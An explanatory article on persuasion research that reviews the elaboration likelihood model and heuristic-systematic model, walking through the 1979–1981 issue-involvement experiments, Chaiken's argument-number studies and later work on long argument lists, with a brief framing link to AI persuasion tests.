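# Issue involvement experiments in persuasion research and what AI tests on weakly held claims measure

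## What do involvement, argument quality and persuasion cues mean?

Issue involvement is the degree to which a person thinks an issue affects them. Social psychologists vary it in persuasion experiments by showing two groups a message about the same policy and leading only one group to expect that the policy will affect their own lives. Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who made this design standard from 1979 onward, wanted to know whether people who change their minds about something they barely care about are persuaded by the reasons in the message or by something else, such as the speaker's title or the number of reasons listed. The same question applies to some tests of how well AI systems persuade people, because those tests use claims that few people hold firm opinions on or that the researchers made up.

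In this literature, an attitude is a general evaluation of a person, object or issue, such as support for a tax or dislike of a candidate. Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, use "persuasion" for any change in an attitude that results from exposure to a communication. A counterattitudinal message supports a position that its reader currently opposes, as when students who do not want harder exams read a case for them.

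By the 1970s, persuasion research had produced many conflicting findings. Nearly every feature that researchers studied increased persuasion in some experiments, made no difference in others and reduced it in the rest. For example, some experiments found that people agreed more with an expert, others found no effect, and a few found that the expert persuaded people less. Petty and Cacioppo thought that much of the conflict would disappear once researchers separated people who were thinking about the message from people who were not.

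### Two routes, one continuum

They built this idea into the elaboration likelihood model (ELM), a theory that people's motivation and ability to think determine whether arguments or cues do more to change their attitudes. Elaboration is the amount of thinking a person does about the arguments in a message. Someone who elaborates a good deal compares the arguments with what they already know, draws inferences from them and judges the proposal on its merits. A cue is a feature that can sway people without their weighing the arguments. Some cues work through feeling, such as pleasant music in an advertisement. Others work through a rule of thumb, such as "experts are usually right" or "a proposal with so many reasons behind it must be good". Attitude change follows the central route when it results from weighing the arguments, and the peripheral route when it results from a cue, with little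 weighing.

Petty and Cacioppo illustrate the range with a message from the Secretary of the Treasury about tax reform. One citizen goes to the library, consults a tax attorney and reworks his own return under the new rules before he makes up his mind. Another favors the plan because the Secretary seems credible. A third rejects it because he finds any tax increase unacceptable. All three may feel that their opinion is sensible. The ELM assumes that people want to hold correct attitudes but differ in how much work they are willing or able to put in.

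Elaboration means thinking about the merits of a proposal, so people can pay attention and think hard without elaborating. For example, a listener may notice that a speaker is arguing against his own interests, reason at some length about why, and conclude that he must be honest. The ELM still treats this as the peripheral route, since none of the reasoning was about the merits of the proposal. Petty and Cacioppo compare people on this route to a student who has not studied for a multiple-choice exam. The student may understand and remember every question but still choose "b" because "c" was the answer to the last two. People's ability to repeat what a message contained therefore doesn't show that its content changed their minds. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, note that attitudes can change without any learning of the specific information in a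 message, and that people can learn the information without changing their attitudes.

People elaborate only when they are both motivated and able to. Motivation can come from issue involvement or from a general enjoyment of thinking, which psychologists measure as "need for cognition". Ability depends on factors such as prior knowledge, the clarity of the message and distractions in the room. Someone who cares a great deal about a proposal but cannot follow the arguments may have to rely on the speaker's credibility, much as an indifferent person would.

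In the ELM, the amount of thought people give to a message's arguments varies along a continuum, from none to complete elaboration of every argument. "Central" and "peripheral" are names for what happens near the ends. Petty and Cacioppo (1986) call the two routes "qualitatively distinct" in their extreme cases, which gives some support to Kruglanski and Thompson's (1999) description of the ELM as a theory of two qualitatively dissimilar routes. But the ELM also holds that cues become relatively more important as motivation or ability falls, and relatively less important as people scrutinize the arguments more. Most people in most experiments are presumably somewhere in the middle, where both arguments and cues affect their attitudes. If so, asking whether the arguments changed someone's mind means asking how much they contributed relative to the cues.

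People who take the central route can still reach wrong conclusions. Petty and Cacioppo distinguish relatively objective elaboration, in which people try to follow the arguments wherever they lead, from biased elaboration, in which something pushes their thoughts toward one side. A couple choosing a first mortgage can be fairly objective because they want the best loan and do not mind which bank offers it. Parents asking whether their child is a delinquent will find it harder to be objective. The arguments also do not have to be true. Petty and Cacioppo remark that experimenters can pick topics for which strong arguments are available, fabricating the information in them if necessary.

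Petty and Cacioppo predict that the route matters even when people's attitudes move by the same amount. Attitudes formed mostly by weighing arguments should last longer, guide behavior better and stand up better to later counterarguments than attitudes formed mostly from cues. Two messages could therefore produce identical scores on the day of the experiment and quite different ones a month later.

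### One feature, several roles

In Petty and Cacioppo's account, an argument is any information in a message that helps a particular person judge the merits on the points that matter to that person, so the same information can be an argument for one reader and a cue for another. Their chapter illustrates this with an imaginary cigarette advertisement, in which a man and a woman ride horses through mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons why "Calboros" are best. For a smoker over fifty who worries about tar, the list may contain real arguments. For a teenage smoker who mostly wants to look tough, the scenery is the relevant information, and he may have plenty of favorable thoughts about it. For nonsmokers, both the scenery and the list are cues. A nonsmoker over fifty might like the brand for a moment because the mountains are pretty, and a teenage nonsmoker might be impressed that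 there are as many as twenty reasons.

The role of an expert source also depends on how much people are thinking. When they are thinking little, expertise acts as a cue. In a 1981 experiment by Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, experts persuaded people more than non-experts did on a policy of low personal relevance, whatever the quality of the arguments. When people might or might not think carefully, the source can affect whether they do. Petty and Briñol cite a 1995 study in which people read a message more carefully if they doubted the source's trustworthiness than if the source was clearly trustworthy.

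When people are already thinking hard, a source can still matter. It can serve as evidence, as when an attractive endorser shows what a beauty product does, or tilt people's thoughts about an ambiguous message. Petty and Briñol add that it can change how much people trust their own thoughts. In two experiments with Tormala, they gave people a strong or a weak message for a new pain reliever, Confrin, and only afterwards told them that it came from either a federal agency that does medical research or a class report by a fourteen-year-old. The agency produced more favorable attitudes than the class report when the message was strong, but less favorable ones when it was weak, because it gave people more confidence in their negative thoughts. A later experiment found this effect on confidence only when people learned about the source after the message.

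This partly explains why the old findings on expertise looked contradictory. It also makes the theory hard to disprove, because a defender of the ELM can explain after the fact why an expert persuaded people, made no difference or put them off, unless the experimenter has a separate way to tell how much people were thinking.

### Why experimenters write weak arguments on purpose

To vary argument quality, a researcher writes two messages for the same proposal, one with compelling reasons and one with feeble ones, and tests them on people told to think carefully about them. A message counts as strong if the thoughts it prompts are mostly favorable and as weak if they are mostly unfavorable. Petty and Briñol stress that both messages must support the same conclusion, so a weak message argues badly for the proposal rather than arguing against it.

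Then the researcher crosses argument quality with the variable being studied, so that each combination has its own group of readers. In an invented example, a researcher recruits residents of one town and shows them a plan to close a main shopping street to cars on Saturdays. Half read that the plan is for their own town, and half that it is for a town a thousand miles away. Within each half, some read strong arguments (in a year-long trial elsewhere, shop takings rose and injuries fell) and others read weak ones (the street would look better in photographs, and a councillor's cousin likes the idea). Everyone rates the plan from 0 to 10. Residents who read no message give it 5.0 on average, whichever town the plan is for.

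| Where the plan applies | Strong arguments | Weak arguments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own town | 7.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Distant town | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

The gap column shows how much argument quality affected readers' views. The gap was four points for people reading about their own town, which means they told good reasons from bad ones, and they could hardly have done that without weighing them. People reading about the distant town scarcely distinguished the two. They moved slightly toward the plan even when the case for it was silly, so something other than the merits of the arguments probably influenced them.

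A researcher who looked at only one message, or only at the average, would have drawn the wrong conclusion. On the strong message alone, involvement seems to help persuasion (7.5 against 5.8), and on the weak message alone it seems to hurt (3.5 against 5.2). The average over both messages is 5.5 in each row, so involvement seems to have no effect. Findings in the 1970s conflicted in roughly this way. The real experiments of 1979 found the crossed pattern, with personal relevance making strong arguments more persuasive and weak ones less so. Distraction, which lowers people's ability to think about a message, has the opposite effect. In a 1976 study, it made strong arguments less persuasive and weak ones more persuasive.

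A small gap between the effects of strong and weak arguments is harder to interpret than a large one. Inattention can shrink the gap, but so can biased thinking, because readers determined to reject the plan may study every argument carefully and dismiss them all. A small gap also doesn't show what influenced the inattentive readers. To find out, the researcher has to vary the suspected cue too, for example by attributing the plan to a traffic engineer for some readers and to a teenager for others.

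The pretest is also somewhat circular. *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo’s ‘Strong’ And ‘Weak’* (2002) includes a 1990 passage in which O'Keefe complained that if strong and weak messages failed to produce different attitudes in people who were thinking hard, nobody would count this against the theory, because researchers could decide that the messages had not been strong and weak after all. The pretest establishes which reasons people like on reflection, but not whether those reasons are good or what makes them good.

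### "Involvement" before 1979

Early work on involvement concerned attitudes that people experience "as being part of me", a phrase from Muzafer Sherif and Hadley Cantril's *The Psychology of Ego-Involvements* (1947) that Johnson and Eagly (1989) quote in *Effects of Involvement on Persuasion*. Bender (1948), reviewing the 1947 book, noted that these included the warm attitudes people have as members of a group as well as vested interests. Sherif and others went on to develop social judgment theory, which divides the possible positions on an issue into those a person accepts, rejects or is noncommittal about. They judged how involved a person was by the relative size of these three ranges. In *Personal Involvement, Social Judgment, and Action*, Carolyn Sherif, Kelly and colleagues (1973) report a study in which Indian students at American universities sorted fifty statements about India.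 Ten committed nationalists rejected about 30 of the statements on average and were noncommittal on fewer than 4. Ten students who also thought well of India, but took no part in Indian affairs, rejected about 15 and were noncommittal on 13. Across the team's studies, more involved people changed their attitudes less in response to short messages.

In *Audience Involvement in Advertising*, Greenwald and Leavitt (1984) found that researchers agreed only that high involvement meant, approximately, personal relevance or importance. One writer on advertising had defined involvement as the number of connections per minute that a viewer makes between an advertisement and his own life, and another had defined it as a state of arousal. Some theories predicted that high involvement would make people change their minds more, and others predicted that it would make them resist. Petty and Cacioppo took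 their own issue involvement to be the same thing that the social judgment researchers had studied. Johnson and Eagly disagreed, and proposed distinguishing three kinds of involvement, based on a person's values, the outcomes the person wants, and the impression the person hopes to make on others.

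## What happened when the same policy did or did not affect the listener?

To learn how involvement affects persuasion, an experimenter has to change how much people have at stake and keep everything else the same. Researchers in the social judgment tradition mostly had not done this. Some compared members of groups that campaigned on an issue with people outside those groups, but the members usually held different opinions and also cared more. Others sorted people by how important they said an issue was, or compared an issue known to stir people up with one known not to. If the involved people then changed their minds less, the cause could have been their involvement, their starting opinions or the issue itself.

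Petty and Cacioppo's design, in which everyone hears about the same policy, avoids this problem. Johnson and Eagly trace the design to Apsler and Sears's *Warning, personal involvement, and attitude change* (1968) and attribute its later popularity to its frequent use by Petty, Cacioppo and their colleagues. In some experiments, the speaker proposes a change either at the students' own university or at a distant one they know little about. In others, the change would come to their own university either next year or in ten years, when they will have left. Because the experimenter decides who hears which version, students who would be affected should otherwise resemble those who would not.

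### The 1979 experiments

Petty and Cacioppo's two 1979 experiments varied whether a proposed policy would affect the students who heard it. In one, a speaker argued for changing the hours when men and women could visit each other in university dormitories. Some students heard the proposal for their own university, and others heard it for a college they probably knew little about. In the other, the speaker argued that undergraduates should take a comprehensive exam, either at the students' own university or at a distant one.

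Both policies affect things students want. Johnson and Eagly point out that visiting hours affect students' social lives and how they balance them with their studies, and that a comprehensive exam affects whether they get a degree. They also think neither issue would have been very familiar to students, or closely tied to their values in the way that abortion or arms control is. So the students who stood to take the exam probably began with no firmer opinion about it than the students who did not, though they had more reason to form one.

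In the exam experiment, Petty and Cacioppo also varied argument quality. Students who expected the exam at their own university agreed more with strong arguments than the other students did, and less with weak ones. In the words of the article's title, issue involvement "can increase or decrease persuasion".

Petty and Cacioppo explained the pattern by how much students thought about the message, and that year they reported some direct evidence. Students' thoughts about a message predicted their agreement with it better when the issue mattered to them than when it did not. Alone, this correlation is weak evidence, since people who already agree with a speaker may come up with favorable thoughts to match. The effect of argument quality is stronger evidence because the experimenters decided which arguments each student heard.

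The exam experiment could not show what students with nothing at stake relied on instead, because Petty and Cacioppo had not varied a cue. Two earlier studies, from 1969 and 1970, had found that a source's credibility mattered more when involvement was low. Chaiken (1980) had varied both the source and the message, but varied the message by changing the number of arguments, which people can count without judging their quality. Nobody had varied involvement, the source and the quality of the arguments in a single experiment.

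### An exam next year or in ten years

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested this with 145 University of Missouri undergraduates, who took part for extra credit in an introductory psychology course. The students came in groups of 3 to 16 and sat in cubicles where they could not see or talk to each other.

The students read a cover story saying that the university was reassessing its academic programs and that the new chancellor wanted recommendations for policy changes. According to the story, he had asked various people and groups to prepare statements, which the university had recorded for possible broadcast on a campus radio station. The psychology department was having students rate the broadcast quality of the recordings. Each student then heard one tape over headphones. On every tape, the same male speaker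 argued that seniors should have to take a comprehensive exam in their major to graduate.

The experimenters varied three things, one of which was involvement. Half the students read that the chancellor was looking for changes to make the following year, and the other half read that the changes would take effect in ten years. Because only the date differed, this version avoids a problem with the distant-university version, where students may also be unsure whether the arguments fit a place they don't know.

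To vary the source, the researchers told half the participants that the tape was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor of education. They told the rest that it was based on a report by a class at a local high school.

The third factor was the quality of the arguments. Every tape contained eight arguments, either all strong or all weak, as sorted by a pretest in the usual way. The two versions were equally long and, according to a pretest, equally easy to follow. The strong version relied on statistics and data, such as the claim that comprehensive exams had reversed a decline in standardized test scores at other universities. The weak version used quotations, personal opinion and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken a comprehensive exam and now held a prestigious academic job.

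The strong version had only a small advantage among students who had no reason to think hard. If listeners had been impressed by the presence of statistics without thinking about them, that advantage should have been nearly as large as it was among students the policy affected.

Two dates, two sources and two sets of arguments make eight combinations, called a 2×2×2 design. With 145 students, each combination had about 18.

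After the tape, the experimenters told students that their own views of the exam might color their ratings of the recording, and asked for those views. Students rated comprehensive exams on four nine-point scales (good or bad, beneficial or harmful, foolish or wise, favorable or unfavorable). They also rated how far they agreed with the proposal, from 1 to 11. Petty and colleagues put both measures on a common scale, where 0 is the average student's score and 1 is roughly one standard deviation above it, and averaged them. The students then rated the speaker's voice and delivery to keep up the pretense, answered questions that checked whether the three manipulations had worked, and had four minutes to list as many of the arguments as they could remember.

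### What the students went by

Overall, students agreed with the tape more after strong arguments than after weak ones, and more when it came from the Carnegie Commission than from the high-school class. The date on its own made no reliable difference. The four groups told the exam would start next year averaged 0.07, and the four told it would start in ten years averaged −0.03. Students facing the exam were therefore no more hostile to it than students who would escape it, though self-interest might have made them so.

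The date changed how much the arguments and the source mattered. Statisticians call this an interaction and test for it with an F statistic, which compares the size of an effect with the ordinary variation between people in the same group. The interaction between the date and the quality of the arguments had an F of 6.05, and a value that large would arise by chance less than 2 percent of the time. The interaction between the date and the source had an F of 3.92.

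With this many students, F must reach about 3.91 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level. The source result only just passed that threshold, so slightly different answers from one or two students could have made it nonsignificant. The argument result was less sensitive to such changes.

These are the average attitudes in the eight groups:

| When the exam would start | Arguments | Carnegie Commission | High-school class |
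|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students who heard no tape averaged −0.18.

For students facing the exam, strong arguments gave an average of about 0.63 across the two sources (0.64 and 0.61), and weak ones gave −0.48 (−0.38 and −0.58). The gap of about 1.11 measures how much the arguments mattered to these students. For students whose university would bring in the exam in ten years, the averages were 0.14 for strong arguments and about −0.20 for weak ones, a gap of 0.34. Averaging across the two kinds of argument instead gives the figures for comparing the sources.

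| Gap in attitude | Exam next year | Exam in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Strong minus weak arguments | 1.11 | 0.34 |
| Carnegie Commission minus high-school class | 0.12 | 0.71 |

Whether the report came from a national commission or from teenagers hardly affected listeners' attitudes when the exam was a year away. When it was ten years away, the source affected their attitudes about twice as much as the arguments did.

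The gap for arguments in the ten-year groups was 0.34, a bit under a third of what it was for students facing the exam. Petty and colleagues found that it was not statistically significant, but that does not show that people with little at stake ignore the arguments and go by the source, as summaries of this experiment tend to say. The F for the interaction implies a standard error of about 0.22 for each of the four gaps. The true gap for arguments among the ten-year students could therefore plausibly be anything from just below zero to nearly 0.8, and the gap for the source among students facing the exam could be as large as 0.55. The experiment is good evidence that a stake in the issue shifts the balance between arguments and cues, but it is too small to show how much arguments still matter when the stake is low or how much cues still matter when it is high. Petty and Cacioppo's later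 formulation of the ELM is also about relative importance, so it predicts a gap that shrinks without disappearing.

In the ten-year condition, strong arguments beat weak ones by 0.52 when the source was the high-school class, but by only 0.15 when it was the Carnegie Commission. Perhaps the students listened more closely to a source they had reason to doubt, as people did in the 1995 study of untrustworthy sources that Petty and Briñol describe. This is speculation, since each group had only 18 students and the analysis showed no sign of a three-way interaction.

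Among these students, the Carnegie Commission's advantage over the high-school class was clearest when the arguments were weak. Weak arguments scored 0.25 when attributed to the Commission and −0.64 when attributed to the class, a significant difference. For strong arguments, the difference was in the same direction (0.40 against −0.12) but not significant. Students who thought a Princeton professor had chaired the commission responded mildly favorably to the eight weak arguments, one of which was an anecdote about the author's friend.

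### Which groups were persuaded at all

The gaps are differences between groups of listeners, so they do not show whether the tape changed anybody's view. To test that, Petty and colleagues needed a comparison group of students who had heard no message. The journal's reviewers suggested adding one, and the team collected the data about two years after the main experiment.

These 18 students filled in a survey of campus issues. The exam was the fifth issue, placed among others so that students wouldn't dwell on it. Thinking about an issue can make attitudes more extreme even when people hear no message. Half the students read that the university was considering the exam for next year, and half read that it was considering it for ten years' time. The two groups' answers did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them, but with about nine students in each group, only a large difference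 would have been statistically significant.

Only two of the eight groups that heard a tape differed significantly from these students. Both had heard strong arguments for an exam that would start the following year. One group's arguments were attributed to the Carnegie Commission and the other's to the high-school class. Both groups scored about 0.8 above the no-message group.

None of the groups with little at stake was reliably more persuaded than the students who heard nothing. The closest was the group that heard strong arguments from the Carnegie Commission, which scored 0.58 higher than those students. The experiment supports the claim that an expert source persuades uninvolved people more than a non-expert source does. The claim readers are likely to remember, that an expert source persuades uninvolved people, has much weaker support.

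Part of the source effect may have come from students shifting away from the high-school class's position, which psychologists call a boomerang effect. Among students told the exam was ten years away, those who heard the Carnegie Commission's report averaged about 0.5 above the no-message group, and those who heard the class's report averaged about 0.2 below it, which together make up the gap of 0.71. Something similar happened with arguments among the students facing the exam. Strong arguments left them about 0.8 above the no-message group, and weak ones about 0.3 below.

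The largest boomerangs were in the two groups that heard weak arguments from the high-school class, though neither was significant. Petty and colleagues speculated that students with little at stake were rejecting the class, while students with a lot at stake were rejecting the arguments. The two groups' final attitudes were almost the same (−0.64 and −0.58), so a researcher could not have told these reasons apart from the scores alone.

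The two-year delay in collecting the no-message group weakens the claims about who moved from the baseline, because student opinion could have drifted in that time. It does not affect the comparisons between listeners, since the tests of the two interactions did not use that group. Petty and colleagues also had a little pilot data on the same question from around the time of the main experiment, and the agreement ratings from the two periods did not differ significantly.

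### Did the students take the bait?

The experiment checked involvement with one question, which asked students how likely it was that the University of Missouri would bring in comprehensive exams while they were there. On a scale from 1 to 11, students who had read about exams starting next year averaged 5.5, and those who had read about exams starting in ten years averaged 2.7. The difference was significant. The article prints the probability as under 0.2, but this is evidently a slip, since an F of 5.12 corresponds to about 0.025.

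But 5.5 is slightly below the middle of the scale. The "high involvement" students thought the exam was possible rather than likely, and many presumably doubted it would ever happen to them. The question also measured only whether students expected the exam, not how much they would mind it. A senior about to graduate and a first-year student dreading the exam could have chosen the same number and meant very different things by it.

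A half-believed threat of having to take an exam more than tripled the effect of argument quality, so a stronger threat might increase it further. But the experiment included nobody who was deeply involved in the issue, such as a student campaigning against the exam, so it doesn't show how such people would respond.

The checks on the other two manipulations worked. Students rated the quality of the strong arguments at 8.9 and the weak ones at 4.5. They rated the author's qualifications at 6.8 when the report was attributed to the Carnegie Commission and 5.7 when it was attributed to a high-school class, a fairly small difference given the labels. Argument quality affected this rating more. Students who had heard strong arguments rated the author's qualifications at 7.6, and those who had heard weak ones gave 4.9, even though the question asked them to set aside what they thought of the message.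 People evidently judge expertise partly by what a speaker says. When nobody announces a source's credentials, good arguments might therefore have a second, indirect effect by making the speaker seem trustworthy.

Students remembered more of the strong arguments (4.2 of the eight) than the weak ones (3.2), but neither the date nor the source affected how many they remembered. This suggests that the ten-year students, who had little at stake, had not simply tuned out. They could probably also tell good arguments from bad, since the researchers report no sign that the date affected students' ratings of argument quality.

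That judgment seems to have had less effect on their own opinion of the exam. The number of arguments students remembered was also nearly unrelated to how far they agreed, with a correlation of 0.05 among those who heard strong arguments and −0.09 among those who heard weak ones.

The 1981 article reports no measure of what students thought while they listened. Its conclusion that students facing the exam thought harder is based on the larger difference in how much strong and weak arguments persuaded them, and on the thoughts Petty and Cacioppo collected in 1979.

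### Why a stake should make people weigh arguments

Petty and colleagues explain the effect by motivation and ability, the two things elaboration depends on. On motivation, they add that people can more easily defend an opinion they have thought through, and that people with little at stake may care less about being right than about saving effort or how their opinion looks to others.

They doubt that differences in ability explain much here. People have usually thought more about things that affect them, but a Missouri student knew the same things about comprehensive exams whether the chancellor's changes were one year away or ten. They leave open a subtler version, in which learning that a policy will affect you brings your own circumstances to mind and makes an argument's implications easier to see. The experiment does not separate that effect from the effect of wanting to be right.

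Even people with little at stake may weigh a message's arguments, depending on how it is written. In another 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and Martin Heesacker found that adding rhetorical questions to a message made students with little at stake think about it more, but interfered with the thinking of students with a lot at stake.

Petty and colleagues also suggested that their results might explain why persuasion researchers had studied speakers' credibility and attractiveness so much more than what speakers said. These researchers had traditionally used messages of little personal relevance to participants. The attitude researchers Martin Fishbein and Icek Ajzen had just complained that neglect of the information in messages was probably the field's most serious problem. Petty and colleagues replied that neglecting cues such as a speaker's credibility would be equally wrong, since each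 kind of influence dominates under some conditions.

The experiment's figures illustrate how much the choice of topic can matter. A researcher who ran only the ten-year half would have found a source effect of 0.71 and an argument effect of 0.34, and might have advised persuaders to find a prestigious spokesman. A researcher who ran only the next-year half would have found a source effect of 0.12 and an argument effect of 1.11, and might have advised them to improve their case. Both would have used the same speaker, university and proposal, and neither could have noticed that the starting date had determined the result.

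## Can the number of arguments or a famous endorser stand in for good reasons?

The comprehensive-exam experiment compared the effect of good arguments with the effect of an expert source. A year earlier, in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), the psychologist Shelly Chaiken had made a similar comparison, but she varied how many arguments a speaker gave and how likable he was. She concluded that involved students responded to the number of arguments and uninvolved students to the speaker. She treated the number of arguments as part of a message's content, so its effect seemed to show that involved students had worked through the content. But a long list can also impress a reader who hasn't judged any of the arguments on it.

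### Two arguments or six

In Chaiken's first experiment, undergraduates at the University of Massachusetts read an interview with a university administrator. He argued either that people should sleep much less than eight hours a night or that the university should switch from two semesters to a trimester system. Students in a pretest disagreed with both positions and rated both topics as neither important nor unimportant.

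Chaiken varied involvement by changing which topic students expected to discuss later. She told them that at a second session, which never took place, they would each be interviewed on an assigned topic and then discuss it in a group. Some students then read about their assigned topic, and the others read about a different one. Psychologists call this response involvement because the students have a stake in the opinion they will have to express, whatever happens to the policy.

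The interviewer asked the administrator how he liked working with undergraduates, and the administrator called them either responsible and mature or irresponsible and immature. He then gave either six arguments for his position or two that Chaiken had picked at random from those six.

The 183 students in the analysis rated their agreement on a 15-point scale. The table shows the average change in opinion toward the administrator's position, relative to students who had read about the other topic.

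| Topic the student read about | Speaker | Six arguments | Two arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one they expected to discuss | Likable | 2.79 | 2.20 |
| The one they expected to discuss | Unlikable | 3.28 | 0.48 |
| A different one | Likable | 3.16 | 1.98 |
| A different one | Unlikable | 1.41 | 0.95 |

Among students who expected to discuss the topic, six arguments produced about 1.7 points more change than two, and the likable speaker produced 0.6 more than the unlikable one. Among the other students, six arguments produced 0.8 more than two, and the likable speaker 1.4 more than the unlikable one. When Chaiken tested the two groups separately, only the number of arguments had a significant effect on the involved students, and only likability had one on the uninvolved students.

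This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an effect can pass the 5 percent threshold in one group and miss it in another even when the two effects are about the same size. The proper test is the interaction, which tests whether the two effects differ, and neither interaction came close to significance. Even if involvement made no difference, chance would produce interactions at least this large about one time in four.

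In Chaiken's first experiment, the involved students' response to the number of arguments also seemed to depend on who was speaking. Six arguments were more persuasive than two by 2.8 points when the speaker was unlikable, but by only 0.6 when he was likable. When there were only two arguments, involved students agreed more with the likable speaker. This pattern fell short of significance, so it may be noise. Chaiken saw a similar hint in her second experiment and suggested that people who are trying to judge a message's content may fall back on the speaker when the message gives them too little to judge.

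Chaiken's other measures fit her account better. Involved students spent longer reading and remembered slightly more arguments than uninvolved students (2.4 against 2.0). The number of favorable thoughts they listed about the message also correlated more strongly with how much their opinions changed (0.41 against 0.20).

About ten days later, an experimenter phoned the students, pretending to conduct a campus opinion survey. The involved students had kept nearly all of their opinion change. The uninvolved students who had read the likable speaker's message had lost more than a third of theirs, which fell from 2.59 points to 1.65. Chaiken expected this if these students had agreed because they liked the speaker and had few reasons of their own for the new opinion.

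Which feature of the speaker the students responded to is less clear. They thought the likable administrator was also more expert, more trustworthy and less biased. Among uninvolved students, how expert he seemed predicted opinion change better than how attractive he seemed.

### Five arguments against a pleasant speaker

For her second experiment, Chaiken asked 80 students in her introductory course at the University of Toronto to stay after class. They read a speech in favor of a trimester system that the university might adopt in either 1981 or 1985. Changing the date varied issue involvement, as in the exam experiment.

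This time, Chaiken paired the likable speaker with one argument and the unlikable speaker with five. The likable administrator compared the university and the city of Toronto favorably with Vancouver, where he had worked before, and the unlikable one did the reverse.

Students who expected the change in 1985 moved 4.68 points toward the likable man with one argument and only 2.18 toward the unlikable man with five. Students who expected it in 1981 moved 2.78 points toward the likable man and 3.73 toward the unlikable one. The interaction was significant, but the 1981 group's preference for five arguments was not, so the experiment is better evidence that involvement changed what students relied on than that the 1981 group preferred five arguments. Because every likable speaker gave one argument and every unlikable speaker gave five, the experiment can't separate the speaker's effect from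 that of the arguments.

### Rules of thumb and the peripheral route

Chaiken's explanation is now known as the heuristic-systematic model. In systematic processing, people work to understand a message's arguments and judge whether they support the conclusion. In heuristic processing, people apply a simple rule learned from experience, such as "people generally agree with people they like". Applying a rule saves effort but is less reliable, because it sometimes leads people to accept conclusions they would have rejected after reading the arguments carefully, or to reject ones they would have accepted.

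Chaiken therefore expected people to make the effort when being right matters more to them than saving work. Being right may matter more because the topic affects them, because they will have to defend their opinion, or because their opinion affects someone else, as a juror's does.

Chaiken's heuristic model is close to the ELM, and both predict that a stake in the issue will shift people from cues toward arguments. They differ mainly in what happens when people put in little effort. In Chaiken's model, people still judge whether the conclusion is valid, but they use a rule to do it. The ELM's peripheral route also covers cues that work through feeling, with no judgment of validity. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* therefore treats the heuristic model as one of several theories about how attitudes change without scrutiny of the arguments. Another is self-perception theory,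 in which people infer what they like from what they have done ("if I bought it, I must like it").

The theories also led researchers to classify message features differently. Chaiken's 1980 article lists the amount of argument, its validity and how easy it is to follow among the message characteristics that should matter more in systematic processing. In the ELM, a long list, like the twenty reasons in the cigarette advertisement, can be an argument for one reader and a cue for another.

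### Nine weak arguments

Readers may find six arguments more persuasive than two because they have weighed them and found them good, or because they assume that more reasons make a better case. In her experiments, Chaiken could not distinguish these explanations by their effect on opinion, because her long and short messages drew on the same pool of arguments.

Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, describe the rule as "length implies strength". People may learn this rule if strong cases usually come with longer and more detailed arguments. It could be right quite often, which would explain why people keep using it. By 1982, Chaiken had suggested that people may apply a rule when they respond to surface features of a message, such as its length.

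Petty and Cacioppo tested this in a 1984 experiment by varying both the number and the quality of the arguments. Undergraduates read an editorial for a campus policy that contained either three or nine arguments, all strong or all weak, under either high or low involvement. The weak arguments are the important part of the design because readers who go by the number should agree more with nine of them than with three, while readers who weigh them should agree less, having seen more bad reasons for the policy.

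Catapano summarizes the results in *15 reasons you should read this article!* (2023). Students with little at stake (low involvement) were persuaded more by nine arguments than by three, whether the arguments were strong or weak. Students with a lot at stake (high involvement) were persuaded more by nine strong arguments than by three strong ones, but less by nine weak arguments than by three weak ones.

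When the arguments were strong, both groups agreed more if there were nine. If Petty and Cacioppo had used only strong arguments, they could not have told that the involved students were weighing the arguments while the uninvolved students were going by the number.

The 1984 result doesn't show that Chaiken's involved students were going by the number of arguments. They may well have weighed six decent arguments and found them better than two, as their reading times and listed thoughts suggest, but the effect of number on their opinions did not establish this. It is also a little odd that number had no significant effect on Chaiken's uninvolved students, who should have been the ones using the rule. The administrator's praise or insults may have given them an easier rule to apply, or the study may have been too small to detect a difference of 0.8.

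People also seem to use the rule more when it comes to mind easily. A grant summary on the research database Grantome cites earlier work in which uninvolved people relied more on "length implies strength" when researchers had made the rule easier to recall.

### When a long list doesn't help

Experiments do not always find an effect of the number of arguments. In *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments*, the researchers worried that students in earlier experiments had not been very involved, so they let some students vote on the questions for their own final exam. They gave students either three or nine arguments, which turned out to be of moderate quality. Neither involvement nor the number of arguments had a significant overall effect on any measure. The ELM predicts little effect of number on involved students here, because mediocre arguments should prompt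 both favorable and unfavorable thoughts. It does predict that uninvolved students will be more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, but an average over both groups could hide this.

A long list can also make people suspicious of its author. Catapano describes three experiments that she ran with Mohamed Hussein and Zakary Tormala. In one, 369 people imagined seeing an Instagram post that gave either three or nine reasons to try a cold-brew coffee. Nine reasons made the poster seem more expert but more biased. People rated the coffee slightly higher after nine reasons, but were no more interested in trying it. In another, 374 people read either one or ten positive reviews of a restaurant by the same reviewer. Ten reviews again made the reviewer seem more expert and more biased, and did not improve people's opinion of the restaurant.

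The team argues that the gain from seeming expert cancelled out the loss from seeming biased. The evidence for this is partly correlational, because the researchers measured how expert and how biased the source seemed but did not vary these impressions separately. They also did not vary involvement or write deliberately weak arguments, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people weighed the reasons. The experiments do show that the number of arguments can affect persuasion by changing what readers think of the source. So if extra arguments don't make a message more persuasive, that doesn't show that readers weighed the arguments and found them poor.

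### A famous face on a razor advertisement

Petty and Cacioppo also wanted to know whether the ELM applied to products, which people may care about less than their exams. In a 1980 study of a shampoo advertisement, they found that argument quality mattered more when the shampoo would be on sale locally, but the endorsers' attractiveness mattered equally either way. They decided that the endorsers' hair may have served as evidence that the shampoo worked. This explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it only after the result had contradicted their prediction.

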